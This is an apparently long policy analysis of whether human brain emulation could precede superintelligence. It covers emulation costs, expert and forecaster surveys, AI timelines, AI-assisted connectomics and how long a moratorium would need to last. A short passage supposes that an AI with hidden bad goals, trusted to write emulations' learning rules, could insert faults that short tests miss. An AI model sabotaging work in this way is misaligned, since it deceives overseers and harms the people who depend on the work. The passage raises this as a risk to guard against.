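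Even at five times human speed, an hour of an emulation's thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times the memo's figure of $200 for a senior professional. This weakens the argument that copying could make up for low speed. Running a thousand copies for four years would cost about $1.4 trillion at these prices and use 20 million chips, about half of the world's stock at the end of 2026 according to a forecast the memo cites. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, and simplified copies might lower it much further if they still behaved like the original over months and years.

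### The money and people available now

The field is tiny compared with these costs. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues count at most about another 5,000 in related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. According to the memo, funding for emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

Connectomics receives more funding, mainly for its value to medicine and basic neuroscience. The BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) describes a grant to a Cambridge team that plans to map complete brains of vertebrates, including mammals, but neither this team nor BRAIN CONNECTS is trying to build an emulation.

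Schons's date for a human emulation depends on funding that nobody has promised. If the field now receives $30 million a year and a human emulation costs $30 billion, paying for it at the current rate would take 1,000 years. Finishing in 20 years would require $1.5 billion a year, a 50-fold increase. The field could not absorb that much money quickly, because new laboratories take years to build and staff. Delaying AI would not alone provide the money, so emulation could still be far from finished after a long delay.

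### How much weight the dates can bear

Sandberg warned that his predictions should be taken with "a great deal of salt" because the inputs were his own guesses. The spread within any one version of the forecast understates the uncertainty. The middle half of the main forecast covers 27 years, but changing the computing curve moves the median by as much as 56 years, from 2059 to 2115.

The later estimates are not independent of one another either. Schons starts from Wellcome's mouse figures and lowers them in line with forecasts by the people developing the new methods. He also helped write the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the memo takes most of its data from that survey and most of its dates from him. If all three point to the 2040s or later, their agreement should therefore be weighed more like one informed estimate than three separate ones.

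Nobody can check forecasters' record on human emulation, because the only forecasts whose dates have passed were plainly too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the same problem with AGI forecasts and recommends using them to plan for a range of futures rather than relying on a single date. This advice matters more for emulation, which has no equivalent of the steady trends in computing power and model performance that AGI forecasters can follow.

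The models are more useful for ruling out early dates than late ones. Without much more capable AI, a human emulation before 2040 would require a scan using at least a thousand microscopes of a kind nobody has yet built, software that traces neurons almost without error, and learning rules that researchers have hardly begun to measure. Several of these steps have to happen in sequence, since it would make little sense to scan a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse. Even Schons's optimistic date is nearly a decade after 2040. The models can't set a similar limit on how late emulation might arrive, because any one of the missing parts could take far longer than anyone has guessed.

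AI could change these estimates more than any other input. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because chemistry limits how fast tissue can soak, swell and take up stain.

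## Expert surveys and AI forecasts, and the length of delay they imply

Estimates from cost models for when a human emulation will arrive range from the 2040s to the next century. Calculating a length of delay from such a date also requires a date for superintelligence. Few surveys cover superintelligence itself. Most cover related milestones, such as AI that matches human professionals or the first conscious computer, and the dates can differ by decades.

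### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey that asked neuroscientists when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200.

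Schons's optimistic dates for mouse and human emulation are decades earlier than the survey's. Of the 312 survey respondents, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. They know brains well, but probably few have estimated the cost of scanning a human one. The worm will provide an early test, since the median neuroscientist gives it only a 10 per cent chance of emulation by 2035, while Schons expects the first emulation of a small animal by about then. A convincing emulation of a worm or fish in the early 2030s would be a good reason to discount the survey's date for human emulation.

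The 2125 figure is also imprecise. Respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so 2125 covers any estimate between about 2110 and 2137. The definition was also strict, requiring an emulation's responses to be indistinguishable from those of the particular brain it copied, which is more than a change in the order of arrival requires. The question didn't specify how much help from AI to assume.

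Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of the memory researchers replied. The invitation described a survey about the neuroscience of memory and did not mention emulation, so uploading enthusiasts should not have been especially likely to reply.

Respondents' doubts about what a preserved brain can reveal may help to explain the late dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them to suppose that researchers had perfectly preserved an animal's brain and had recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that this would be enough, even in theory, to emulate the animal with its long-term memories. The median estimate rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive. Most plans for human emulation rely on the first method. Yet only about a tenth of respondents put the chance of ever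 emulating a human below 10 per cent, so most seem to consider the problem very hard but not hopeless.

Volunteer forecasters expect emulation sooner than the neuroscientists do. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who submits one. In October 2025, the combined estimate from 173 forecasters on its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, half a century before the neuroscientists' date. Metaculus users have a good deal of practice at forecasting, but practice helps less on this question because they will probably wait decades to find out how accurate they were.

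### Which computer will be conscious first

People sometimes cite a different survey as evidence about the order of arrival. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 50 per cent that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system, 15 per cent that it would be a brain simulation, 10 per cent that it would have another design, such as a neuromorphic or quantum computer, and 20 per cent that nobody would ever create one.

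These experts gave brain simulations an 88 per cent chance of being capable of consciousness in principle, against 70 per cent for machine learning. They still expected machine learning to produce consciousness first, for practical reasons. Machine learning systems already exist, and companies are spending heavily to improve them. Past brain simulation projects have missed their goals, and one respondent cited the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. Some respondents also thought investors would now prefer AI that could earn money soon. Another wrote that emulations would come first only if attempts to create conscious machine learning systems stalled.

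The question behind the 15 per cent was about consciousness, so the figure is not the chance that emulation will arrive before superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and is never conscious, and someone emulates a person in 2060. The emulation would be the first digital mind, although it came 30 years after superintelligence. Conversely, if a conscious but fairly weak AI appeared in 2028, it would count as the first digital mind even if emulation then arrived before superintelligence.

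Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that a digital mind of any kind would come before AGI, and the median answer was 27.5 per cent. This figure includes conscious AI, so the probability for emulation alone must be smaller. At least one respondent thought emulation could come before AGI only if there were a coordinated moratorium on AGI built with machine learning.

The survey included a question about a moratorium on creating digital minds, rather than on developing AI. Respondents rated a ban lasting until 2040 from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), leaving aside whether it was feasible. The median rating was 5 and the most common was 6. Only 8 of 65 people rated the ban as bad. Supporters wanted time to study consciousness and build institutions, and some hoped the ban would slow AI in general and leave more time to make it safe. Opponents feared that computing power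 would accumulate during the ban and allow a sudden surge in the number of digital minds when it ended. They also worried about countries that refused to join, and about losing the chance to learn from early, small-scale cases.

None of this amounts to support for putting emulation first. A ban on digital minds would cover conscious human emulations as well as conscious AI, but it would allow AI that nobody thought conscious. A policy meant to make emulation arrive first would have to allow emulations and delay that kind of AI.

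The respondents' written reasons are more useful than their percentages, partly because the sample was not neutral. Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and AI safety organisations, and they warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented. Anders Sandberg and Steven Byrnes took part, so the survey is not fully independent of their arguments about emulation elsewhere.

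Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* asks whether a lasting, sane emulated human will precede any other digital system with most or all core human cognitive abilities. In October 2025, 434 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent. The question compares emulation with AGI, which should arrive before superintelligence, so emulation's chance of beating superintelligence would be somewhat higher. The question has no winner if neither technology exists by 2060, so the forecast leaves out scenarios in which AI is very slow and emulation has the most time.

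### What the AI forecasts are forecasts of

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) traces the forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine and gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. As a test for AGI, he has proposed checking whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which very few humans could have done.

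Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which is an AI that can do the kinds of thinking most people can do. In November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His forecast does not show how soon superintelligence might follow.

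The AI Futures Project, which wants to hold superintelligence off until 2040, forecasts the milestone closest to superintelligence. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, must greatly exceed people, but the step from this milestone might be short. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much, so they are forecasting A in the order condition, the date without intervention.

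Their forecast has also changed recently. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this in 2027, mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so another measurement could move the forecast back.

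METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that trend held, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after a little over six more doublings, or just under two years.

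A time horizon is a measurement, not a forecast date, and it applies best to work that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how AI companies use their own models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Those gaps are only a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation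 between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, but it would have to become far longer before it mattered much to which technology arrives first.

Larger panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other forecasting questions, said 2047. After accounting for the 20 per cent chance of no AGI this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 per cent than 50.

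The definition explains part of the difference between the panel's forecast and Hassabis's. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The panel also forecast the year in which most of its members would agree that such a system existed, which may be later than the year in which it first exists.

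Even so, the later dates deserve less weight than the number of experts suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years also took one to three times as long, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, though a pattern found in short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

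The same people can give very different forecasts depending on how the question defines advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Both dates are far later than the 2026 forecasts from inside the industry. Someone who used 2116 as the date for superintelligence could conclude that emulation was likely to come first even without a delay.

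For superintelligence, 2030 is therefore a reasonable early date and 2050 a cautious late one, and recent experience favours the early end.

### Hanson's prediction

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that emulations will arrive before other human-level AI. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. Emulation needed cheaper computers, better scanners and better models of brain cells, all of which he thought likely within about a century.

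If the researchers' pace had continued, AI would have covered only another 2.5 to 5 per cent of the distance since the book came out. Instead, single models trained on huge amounts of data advanced many subfields at once, and the horizon METR measured rose from about an hour to more than a day between March 2025 and November 2026. Hanson's comparison was wrong to assume that AI would be slow, but its claim that emulation might take up to a century still looks reasonable.

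As of 2024, he still expected emulations before other forms of *cheap* AGI, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* The word "cheap" matters because an AI that could do everything but was very expensive to run would not replace many workers. But it does little to help the case for emulation, because by the 2026 memo's estimate an emulation would cost 40 times as much as a senior professional, far above the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times.

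AISafety.info also compares the question to guessing, before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, whether the first flying machines would flap their wings. Studying birds could teach an engineer enough aerodynamics to build something simpler than a bird. The analogy proves little, but it points to a weakness in Hanson's case. Even if AI had advanced slowly, progress towards emulation could have produced brain-inspired AI first.

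A long moratorium would produce the slow AI progress that Hanson assumed. The forecasts indicate roughly how long the moratorium would have to last.

### The delay that the dates imply

If a policy delays superintelligence but doesn't change when emulation arrives, the delay has to be longer than the gap between their two arrival dates for emulation to come first. Whether the policy also changes the emulation date depends on what it restricts.

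| Human emulation arrives in | Delay if superintelligence would come in 2030 | Delay if superintelligence would come in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 (Schons's optimistic date) | 18 years | None |
| 2064 (Sandberg's median) | 34 years | 14 years |
| 2073 (Metaculus) | 43 years | 23 years |
| 2098 (Schons's date plus 50 years) | 68 years | 48 years |
| 2125 (median neuroscientist) | 95 years | 75 years |

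The emulation dates span 77 years and the AI dates span 20, so better AI forecasts would not narrow the range of implied delays much. Moving the forecast date for superintelligence from 2030 to 2028 adds two years to every figure in the middle column.

The only case that needs no delay pairs the earliest emulation date, 2048, with the latest superintelligence date, 2050. These dates are hard to reconcile, because if AI progressed slowly enough to put superintelligence off until 2050, tracing and proofreading software would probably improve more slowly too, making emulation by 2048 harder to achieve.

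The shortest delay in the middle column, 18 years, is longer than the time since the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that started the current boom in neural networks.

### Why single dates mislead

Both arrival dates are uncertain, so a short delay has some chance of changing which technology arrives first, and a long one can fail to. A table of single dates leaves out this uncertainty. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2032 and emulation in 2064, only a delay of more than 32 years would change the order.

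Suppose, purely for illustration, that each date follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the two are independent. Superintelligence has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 6 years. Emulation has a mean of 2064 and a standard deviation of 20, which matches the width of the middle half of Sandberg's successful runs. The gap between them then has a mean of 32 years and a standard deviation of

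√(6² + 20²) ≈ 20.9 years.

With a delay of D years, the chance that emulation comes first is

P = Φ((D − 32) ÷ 20.9),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The second column of the table comes from this formula. The other two columns change one assumption each.

| Delay | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent, with a 20% chance that emulation never works |
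|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 years | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| 20 years | 28% | 25% | 23% |
| 40 years | 65% | 67% | 52% |

A 20-year delay is shorter than the 32-year gap between the means, but it gives emulation a better than one-in-four chance of arriving first. Someone who thought it much safer for emulation to come first might consider that chance worth having. A 40-year delay, eight years longer than the gap, still fails about a third of the time. A government that wanted to be 90 per cent sure would need a delay of about 59 years. If there is a 20 per cent chance that emulation never works, no delay could raise its chance of arriving first above 80 per cent.

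A positive correlation means that when one date comes early, the other tends to come early too. Cheaper chips would bring both dates forward, and a world war that destroyed chip factories would push both back. A positive correlation keeps the gap closer to its average of 32 years, so delays shorter than 32 years become less likely to work and longer ones more likely. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap falls from 20.9 to 17.8 years. The dates could also be negatively correlated, for instance if AI companies hired away the engineers and bought up the chips that emulation needed. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the chance of success with no delay to 9 per cent and lower the chance with a 40-year delay to 63 per cent.

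Nobody has measured the correlation between the arrival dates of AGI and emulation. One clue is the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, to which 49 forecasters gave a combined answer of 1.5 per cent in December 2024. They evidently did not expect AGI to produce emulation quickly, though the range around that answer was 0.1 to 30 per cent. If AGI did produce emulation quickly, the two dates would be strongly correlated, and the formula would overstate what a delay could achieve because it holds the emulation date fixed.

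The bell curve also overstates the chance of early emulation. About half of the 6 per cent comes from cases in which someone had already emulated a human before 2027. Excluding past dates for both AI and emulation lowers the figure to about 4 per cent. The curve gives a 12 per cent chance of emulation before 2040, but only 2.4 per cent of Sandberg's successful runs reached it by then. The chances of emulation arriving first with no delay or a ten-year delay are therefore probably too high, even if 2064 is the right central date.

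The choice of central date matters far more than any of these corrections. A 40-year delay would move superintelligence from 2032 to 2072. With Sandberg's date, emulation would then probably arrive first. But the median neuroscientist gives human emulation only a 10 per cent chance by 2075, in which case superintelligence would probably still arrive first. The AI Futures Project's target of 2040 would be a much shorter delay. If superintelligence arrived in 2040, emulation would have about a 2 per cent chance of arriving before it on Sandberg's model, and less on the neuroscientists' dates.

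## How the effect depends on what is paused and when

Brain researchers rely on AI, so a halt to AI development would usually change when both emulation and superintelligence arrive. The size of each change depends on which systems the halt covers and how capable AI is when it begins. A ban on all advanced AI could delay emulation by decades. If a ban began just before superintelligence, it might have to last only a few years for emulation to arrive first.

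### What AI has done for brain mapping

AI has helped most with tracing neurons. Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people correct both mistakes by hand. E11 Bio (2024) estimated that this proofreading would take more than 95 per cent of the budget for mapping a mouse brain.

Google's PATHFINDER divides the images into fragments of neurons, finds the ways the fragments could fit together, and scores each combined shape by how much it resembles a real neuron. Schons explains that PATHFINDER learned what neurons look like from thousands of reconstructions that people had already checked. It can therefore reject many false joins that a person would once have had to find. In a test on the axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals) in a block of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. Its developers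 calculated that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster.

How much work would remain depends on the starting figure. An 84-fold cut to the 100,000 person-years estimated in Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* leaves about 1,200. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a starting figure of 300,000 to 1 million, which would leave about 3,600 to 12,000, and Google's numbers fit the lower end of that range better. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, reported that adding artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4 per cent, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If 4.4 per cent of the work is 157 person-years, the total is about 3,600. The speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, leads to almost the same total.

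At the labour costs implied by Wellcome's plan, 3,600 person-years would cost roughly $250–750 million, compared with $7–21 billion before PATHFINDER. Schons expects the total cost of a first mouse connectome to be in the low hundreds of millions, but he assumes software will soon do nearly all the remaining proofreading.

Other tools are moving in that direction by learning from proofreaders' past decisions. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested one on the male fruit fly connectome and found that it could provide 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. The tool also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one person four years, but this completed only another 1.3 per cent of the fly's connections. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) released more than 716,000 expert decisions from fly,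 zebrafish, mouse and human tissue for training such tools. But proofreading is still the slowest step. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) reported that checking and labelling a fly brain still took years of human effort.

Emulation also benefits from products the AI industry developed for itself. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how brain modellers have moved from specialised supercomputers to the graphics processors used for AI, and have adopted software that automatically fits a model's parameters to data, the way AI developers train neural networks.

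### What faster computing cannot shorten

Once AI has made one step cheap, the other steps determine the cost. If AI makes a share p of a project's cost s times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s].

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* puts proofreading at a little over 97 per cent of the cost of a mouse connectome. If proofreading is 97 per cent of the cost and becomes 84 times cheaper, the total falls 24-fold. Even free proofreading would reduce it only about 33-fold. The paper also extrapolates a cost of $20–59 trillion for mapping a human brain by electron microscopy. If proofreading took the same share of that budget and became free, the remaining steps could still cost $600 billion or more.

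The time that laboratory work takes also limits how quickly emulation research can progress. In the 2026 memo's plan for scanning a human brain by expansion microscopy, each cubic millimetre of tissue needs four to five days of embedding in gel, swelling, staining and imaging. A large laboratory could process thousands of blocks at once, but the chemistry would still take several weeks in all. Neurons grown in dishes take months to mature. Animal tests are slow because a mouse has to learn something and remember it before anyone can check whether its emulation remembers it too.

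*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue between David Dalrymple (davidad), Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and their host, ranks the tasks by how soon AI could speed them up. Image analysis came first, in about 2017. Modelling a brain's activity from its wiring should come next, followed by better control of microscopes and then better microscope design. Organising the manufacture and repair of a huge fleet of microscopes comes last, and might require AI close to superintelligence. The participants also expected AI assistants to be good at checking why a simulation disagreed with an experiment, but worse at noticing a biological mechanism that everyone had overlooked.

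Besides chemistry, Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process because it has dozens of interdependent steps, much of the necessary skill comes from years of hands-on training, and ethical rules limit what researchers can do with human tissue. Researchers might also discover that an accurate model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, and have to repeat earlier work.

### Halting all advanced AI, or only general models

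The table compares four policies, taking 2030 as the date of superintelligence without intervention.

| Policy | Date of superintelligence | Date of human emulation | Prospects for emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all advanced AI and chip growth | Later by about the length of the halt | Later, perhaps by decades | Poor unless the halt lasts for generations |
| Halt general frontier models but allow narrow scientific AI | Later, but by less than the length of the halt | Little changed | Possible after 18 years or more |
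| Halt once AI can do research | Later by at most the length of the halt | Much sooner | Possible within a few years |
| No halt, but far more money for emulation | Unchanged or slightly sooner | Sooner | Poor |

A halt to all advanced AI and chip growth would delay superintelligence most reliably, because developers would restart with roughly the hardware they had when they stopped. But it would also leave brain researchers with today's tracing software. At PATHFINDER's present speed, proofreading a human brain would take about nine million person-years, or nearly two million if estimated from the time per neuron. That would take 50,000 full-time proofreaders between 40 and 180 years.

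Under this policy, emulation would require a way to trace neurons without better AI. E11 Bio's method of giving each neuron its own colour might provide one. The freeze on chips would hinder emulation less, because the world already has enough chips to run a human emulation, though doing so would be expensive.

A pause that allowed narrow scientific AI would avoid most of this damage. In the discussion of *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a proposal to emulate a brain without scanning one, a commenter objected that a general pause on AI would also stop work on successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The author agreed that this would be unwise, but replied that most people who talk about a pause mean only general-purpose language models above some capability level.

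PATHFINDER and AlphaFold would be legal under such a rule. Emulation researchers would lose future general models that could write their software and plan their experiments, but Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s would remain possible. For emulation to come first, superintelligence would have to arrive at least 18 years after 2030. The halt might have to last longer than 18 years, because chips would keep improving and developers would make up some of the lost time when it ended.

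Narrow AI may also be hard to define. One participant in the uploading dialogue suggested training a giant model to predict brain activity the way language models predict text. Thiergart thought the main obstacle was a lack of good recordings, and worried that the resulting model could be powerful without being aligned. A regulator might classify the model as neuroscience software because of its training data, although it could turn out to be a general intelligence.

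### More money without a halt

Extra funding could speed up emulation without an agreement to stop AI development, though some of the research might also help AI developers. The size of the human brain makes this difficult. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million of one type of microscope, at $250,000 each, could image a mouse brain in under four years but would need about 9,000 years for a human brain. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take about $90 billion of these microscopes.

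The uploading dialogue reaches a similar figure through a different calculation. A human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which grows to about 1.9 cubic metres when the tissue is expanded 11-fold in each direction. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so finishing in ten years would take around 600,000 microscopes, costing $120 billion at $200,000 each. Mass production would lower the price. If the cost per microscope fell by a fifth each time total output doubled, a new one would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first after 19 doublings.

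Scanning with X-rays from particle accelerators might cost only $3 billion, for 300 beamlines at $10 million each. But X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of protein, so this would work only if researchers could predict a synapse's receptors from its shape. They would first have to test whether they can, by measuring the receptors with a slower method in samples from every part of the brain.

Even very large sums would probably not be enough on their own to put emulation first. Dalrymple described his plan as the first he had seen that might, with unlimited funding, produce human uploads before 2040. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, emulation could still be almost ten years behind. According to the 2026 memo, extra money would have practically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because the field could not absorb it in time. Money would matter more alongside a halt,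 because the halt could be a year shorter for every year of work the money saved.

### A halt once AI can do research

The halt would be shortest if it began when AI could do most scientific research but was not yet superintelligent. AI could then take over the tracing, programming and experimental design, and progress would depend on the speed of physical work. The 2026 memo gives the following schedule.

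| Step | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Build a functional model | 3–12 months | Growing two to four batches of neurons |
| Validate it on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then correcting mistakes |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging about 1.2 million blocks of tissue |

The steps mostly have to happen in order. Researchers need a first version of the functional model before they can learn anything from a mouse emulation, and they need a successful mouse emulation before they risk destroying a human brain to scan it. Together the steps take 7 to 20 months. The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, which would require some overlap between steps, molecular simulations good enough to replace most experiments, no failures, and around $10 billion of equipment. The memo describes more than a year as more realistic.

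That still looks too short for this policy, because the memo assumes that superintelligent AI has removed every obstacle except the physical ones, and the halt is supposed to prevent anyone from building such an AI. Weaker systems would probably choose worse experiments and need more of them. The memo's schedule is also less cautious than its summary, which puts emulation probably several years after AGI, not several months.

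Equipment could cause another delay. By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 microscopes and 1,000–2,000 workers, and scanning it in three months would take about four times as many of each. Manufacturers now produce a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. In the memo's forecast, factories build the extra microscopes while researchers develop the functional model, but the factories would then have to start before anyone knew exactly what the scan needed to record.

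Two to four months of tests on mice would also miss slow errors in an emulation's learning rules. A careful project would test on monkeys as well and run each emulation for much longer. One year is therefore close to the minimum, and three to five years seems a safer assumption for planning.

A more basic objection is that AI at this level would already be dangerous. If it could run a neuroscience programme, it could probably also do the research needed to build its successor, so governments would have to prevent that research while using the AI for almost everything else. They might also have very little time. In their 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down advanced AI development well before that point.

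*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* argues that rewarding an AI for correct answers controls its behaviour but leaves its goals largely unknown. If so, an AI with bad goals could write the learning rules for the first emulated people and introduce faults that no short test would find. If people had good reason to trust the AI with that work, they would have less need for emulations to make AI safe.

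### Emulation without scanning

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes simulating how a brain grows instead of scanning one with microscopes. Researchers would begin with detailed simulations of proteins and train AI models to reproduce their behaviour with much less computation. They would use those models to simulate the parts of a cell, then whole cells, and finally a nervous system developing from an embryo. At each stage they would compare the results with experiments, starting with roundworms.

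The argument for this approach is that a useful emulation has to learn, so it must already include rules for how neurons form and prune their connections. The author suggests that simulating all of development might not be much harder. It might also need less data than it seems to, because a simulation contains millions of copies of the same basic parts, all with the same parameters.

The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. The 2026 memo cites a simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives signals from another neuron. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took roughly 2,400 hours on one processor core. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses and takes about 20 years to mature, so the AI models would have to use far less computation than this kind of simulation, without introducing errors that build up over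 those years.

If the method worked, it would produce a generic human without any real person's memories, who would need a simulated body and an upbringing. At five times human speed, the emulation would reach the age of 20 in four years. It would meet the definition of a working human emulation, but it would not be a copy of anyone already known to be trustworthy.

The author says they have no expertise and calls the idea very speculative. They do not expect people to finish it before superintelligence unless governments pause superintelligence for a long time. A short pause might be enough if human-level AI did the engineering, but they think this is unlikely. A ban on all advanced AI would rule the method out, since it depends on AI models much better than today's at predicting chemistry and biology.

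### The chance that a moratorium lasts long enough

A moratorium can change the order only if it survives until emulation is ready. In the simplest model, it is equally likely to fail at any time. If it lasts L years on average, the chance that it lasts at least T years is

S(T) = e^(−T/L).

| Time needed (T) | Average life of 1 year | Average life of 5 years | Average life of 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
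| 1 year | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 3 years | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| 18 years | Almost zero | 3% | 70% |

A moratorium with an average life of one year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, because a few long ones raise the average. For an even chance of lasting 18 years, a moratorium would need an average life of about 26 years. The late halt is therefore much less demanding than the halt on general models, even if the work takes three years instead of one.

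Emulations would also need time to do something useful before the moratorium ended. Suppose moratoriums last five years on average, building the first emulation takes one year, and the emulation then needs two more years to do safety research. The chance of completing both before the moratorium ends is 55 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for building the emulation alone.

The 2026 memo uses the same model to ask whether spending money on emulation before AGI would improve these odds. It estimates that $100 million would shorten the later work by about 0.3 months. If the work takes T months and the money saves Δ months, the largest possible gain in the chance of finishing in time is about

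Δ ÷ (e × T) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

This maximum occurs when the moratorium's average duration equals the time needed for the work. A much stronger moratorium would last long enough anyway, and a much weaker one would collapse too early even if the work took slightly less time.

The gain is small because only about nine days are saved. A larger saving during a long moratorium would matter more. If emulation needed 18 years and the moratorium lasted 18 years on average, cutting the work to 13 years would raise the chance of success from 37 to 49 per cent. The memo's result is therefore a reason to doubt the value of modest spending before a late halt, but not of a large programme during a long one.

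The assumption of a constant failure rate is probably wrong. A moratorium might become less likely to fail as inspectors gained experience and companies moved into other work. It might also become weaker, because better chips and algorithms would let smaller groups break it, and later politicians might not remember why it existed. If it had a fixed term, it might be most likely to fail when governments had to renew it.

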